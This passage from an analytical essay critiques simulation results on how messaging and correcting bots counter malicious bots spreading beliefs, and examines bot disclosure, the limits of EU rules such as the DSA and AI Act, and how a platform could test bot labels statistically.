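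Ng and Carley conclude that messaging bots are 7% more resource-effective than correcting bots. That figure appears to compare the longest delays achieved, 20.1 steps for messaging bots and 18.8 for correcting bots, rather than the resources used. The 20.1-step delay took as many messaging bots as malicious ones, while the 18.8-step delay took only about half as many correcting bots as malicious ones. The equation printed for messaging bots also doesn't give 20.1 at the point where the paper reports that maximum.

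A larger inconsistency concerns whether helpful bots prevent universal belief or only delay it. In the runs that varied only the number of helpful bots, everyone became a believer after about 25 steps on average. In the runs that varied both kinds, this never happened, although the two sets share some settings. The safest reading is that helpful bots delay universal belief, and that enough messaging bots may prevent it.

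The simulation also assumes that helpful bots are always right and that people read them as readily as anyone else. An honest bot would have to disclose that it is automated, which could weaken its influence, though evidence from conversations is encouraging. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a doubtful belief with a language model that argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell by a similar amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. If labels do little to weaken persuasive AI in general, helpful bots could disclose what they are without losing much influence.

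Someone still has to decide which messages are accurate. This is manageable for a question like whether vaccines contain microchips, but much harder for a tax or a war, where opponents would see a government's helpful bots as propaganda. The defender also can't cancel a campaign's influence exactly, because that would require knowing what people would say without any bots. A health agency might do better with a few openly labeled accounts that many people choose to follow than with hundreds that flood their feeds.

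### Where the step from model to rule is weak

None of these laws limits the number of bots, their share of posts or their influence, and none takes a threshold from a voter model. The numbers they do contain, such as the DSA's 45 million users, measure the size of a service. A company assessing its systemic risks could use the model to compare scenarios, but neither the DSA nor the AI Act defines how large a shift in opinion would count as a risk.

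Researchers have not produced the numbers needed to set such a limit. They have fitted fixed influence to election results and computed the effect of bots on real follower networks, but no study seems to have measured, on a live platform, how much more or less readily people copy a bot than a person. The label experiments don't measure this either, because they test messages outside any network.

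A platform could measure the effect of a label by introducing it first in some communities, chosen at random. Suppose each community resembles the example, with 1,000 individuals, 30 bots and 20 stubborn opponents. If labels halved the bots' weight, the average would be about five points lower after ten rounds. Random swings are larger than that, so an analyst would need roughly 35 communities with labels and 35 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If labels cut the weight by only a tenth, the difference would be under one point, and the analyst would need around 900 of each. A platform that tested labels in a few dozen communities and found no difference could conclude only that the effect is not large.

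Even with better measurements, a regulator would still have to decide what to aim for. The model gives the average opinion with and without bots, but the average without them also depends on which stubborn people post most and on what the recommender shows. A regulator who capped bots to keep opinion "undistorted" would have to treat one of these bot-free averages as the proper result. Disclosure and identity rules do not require that choice because they apply to every side. They can still move the average, as the posting limit did when it silenced two busy activists but did not affect the bots.
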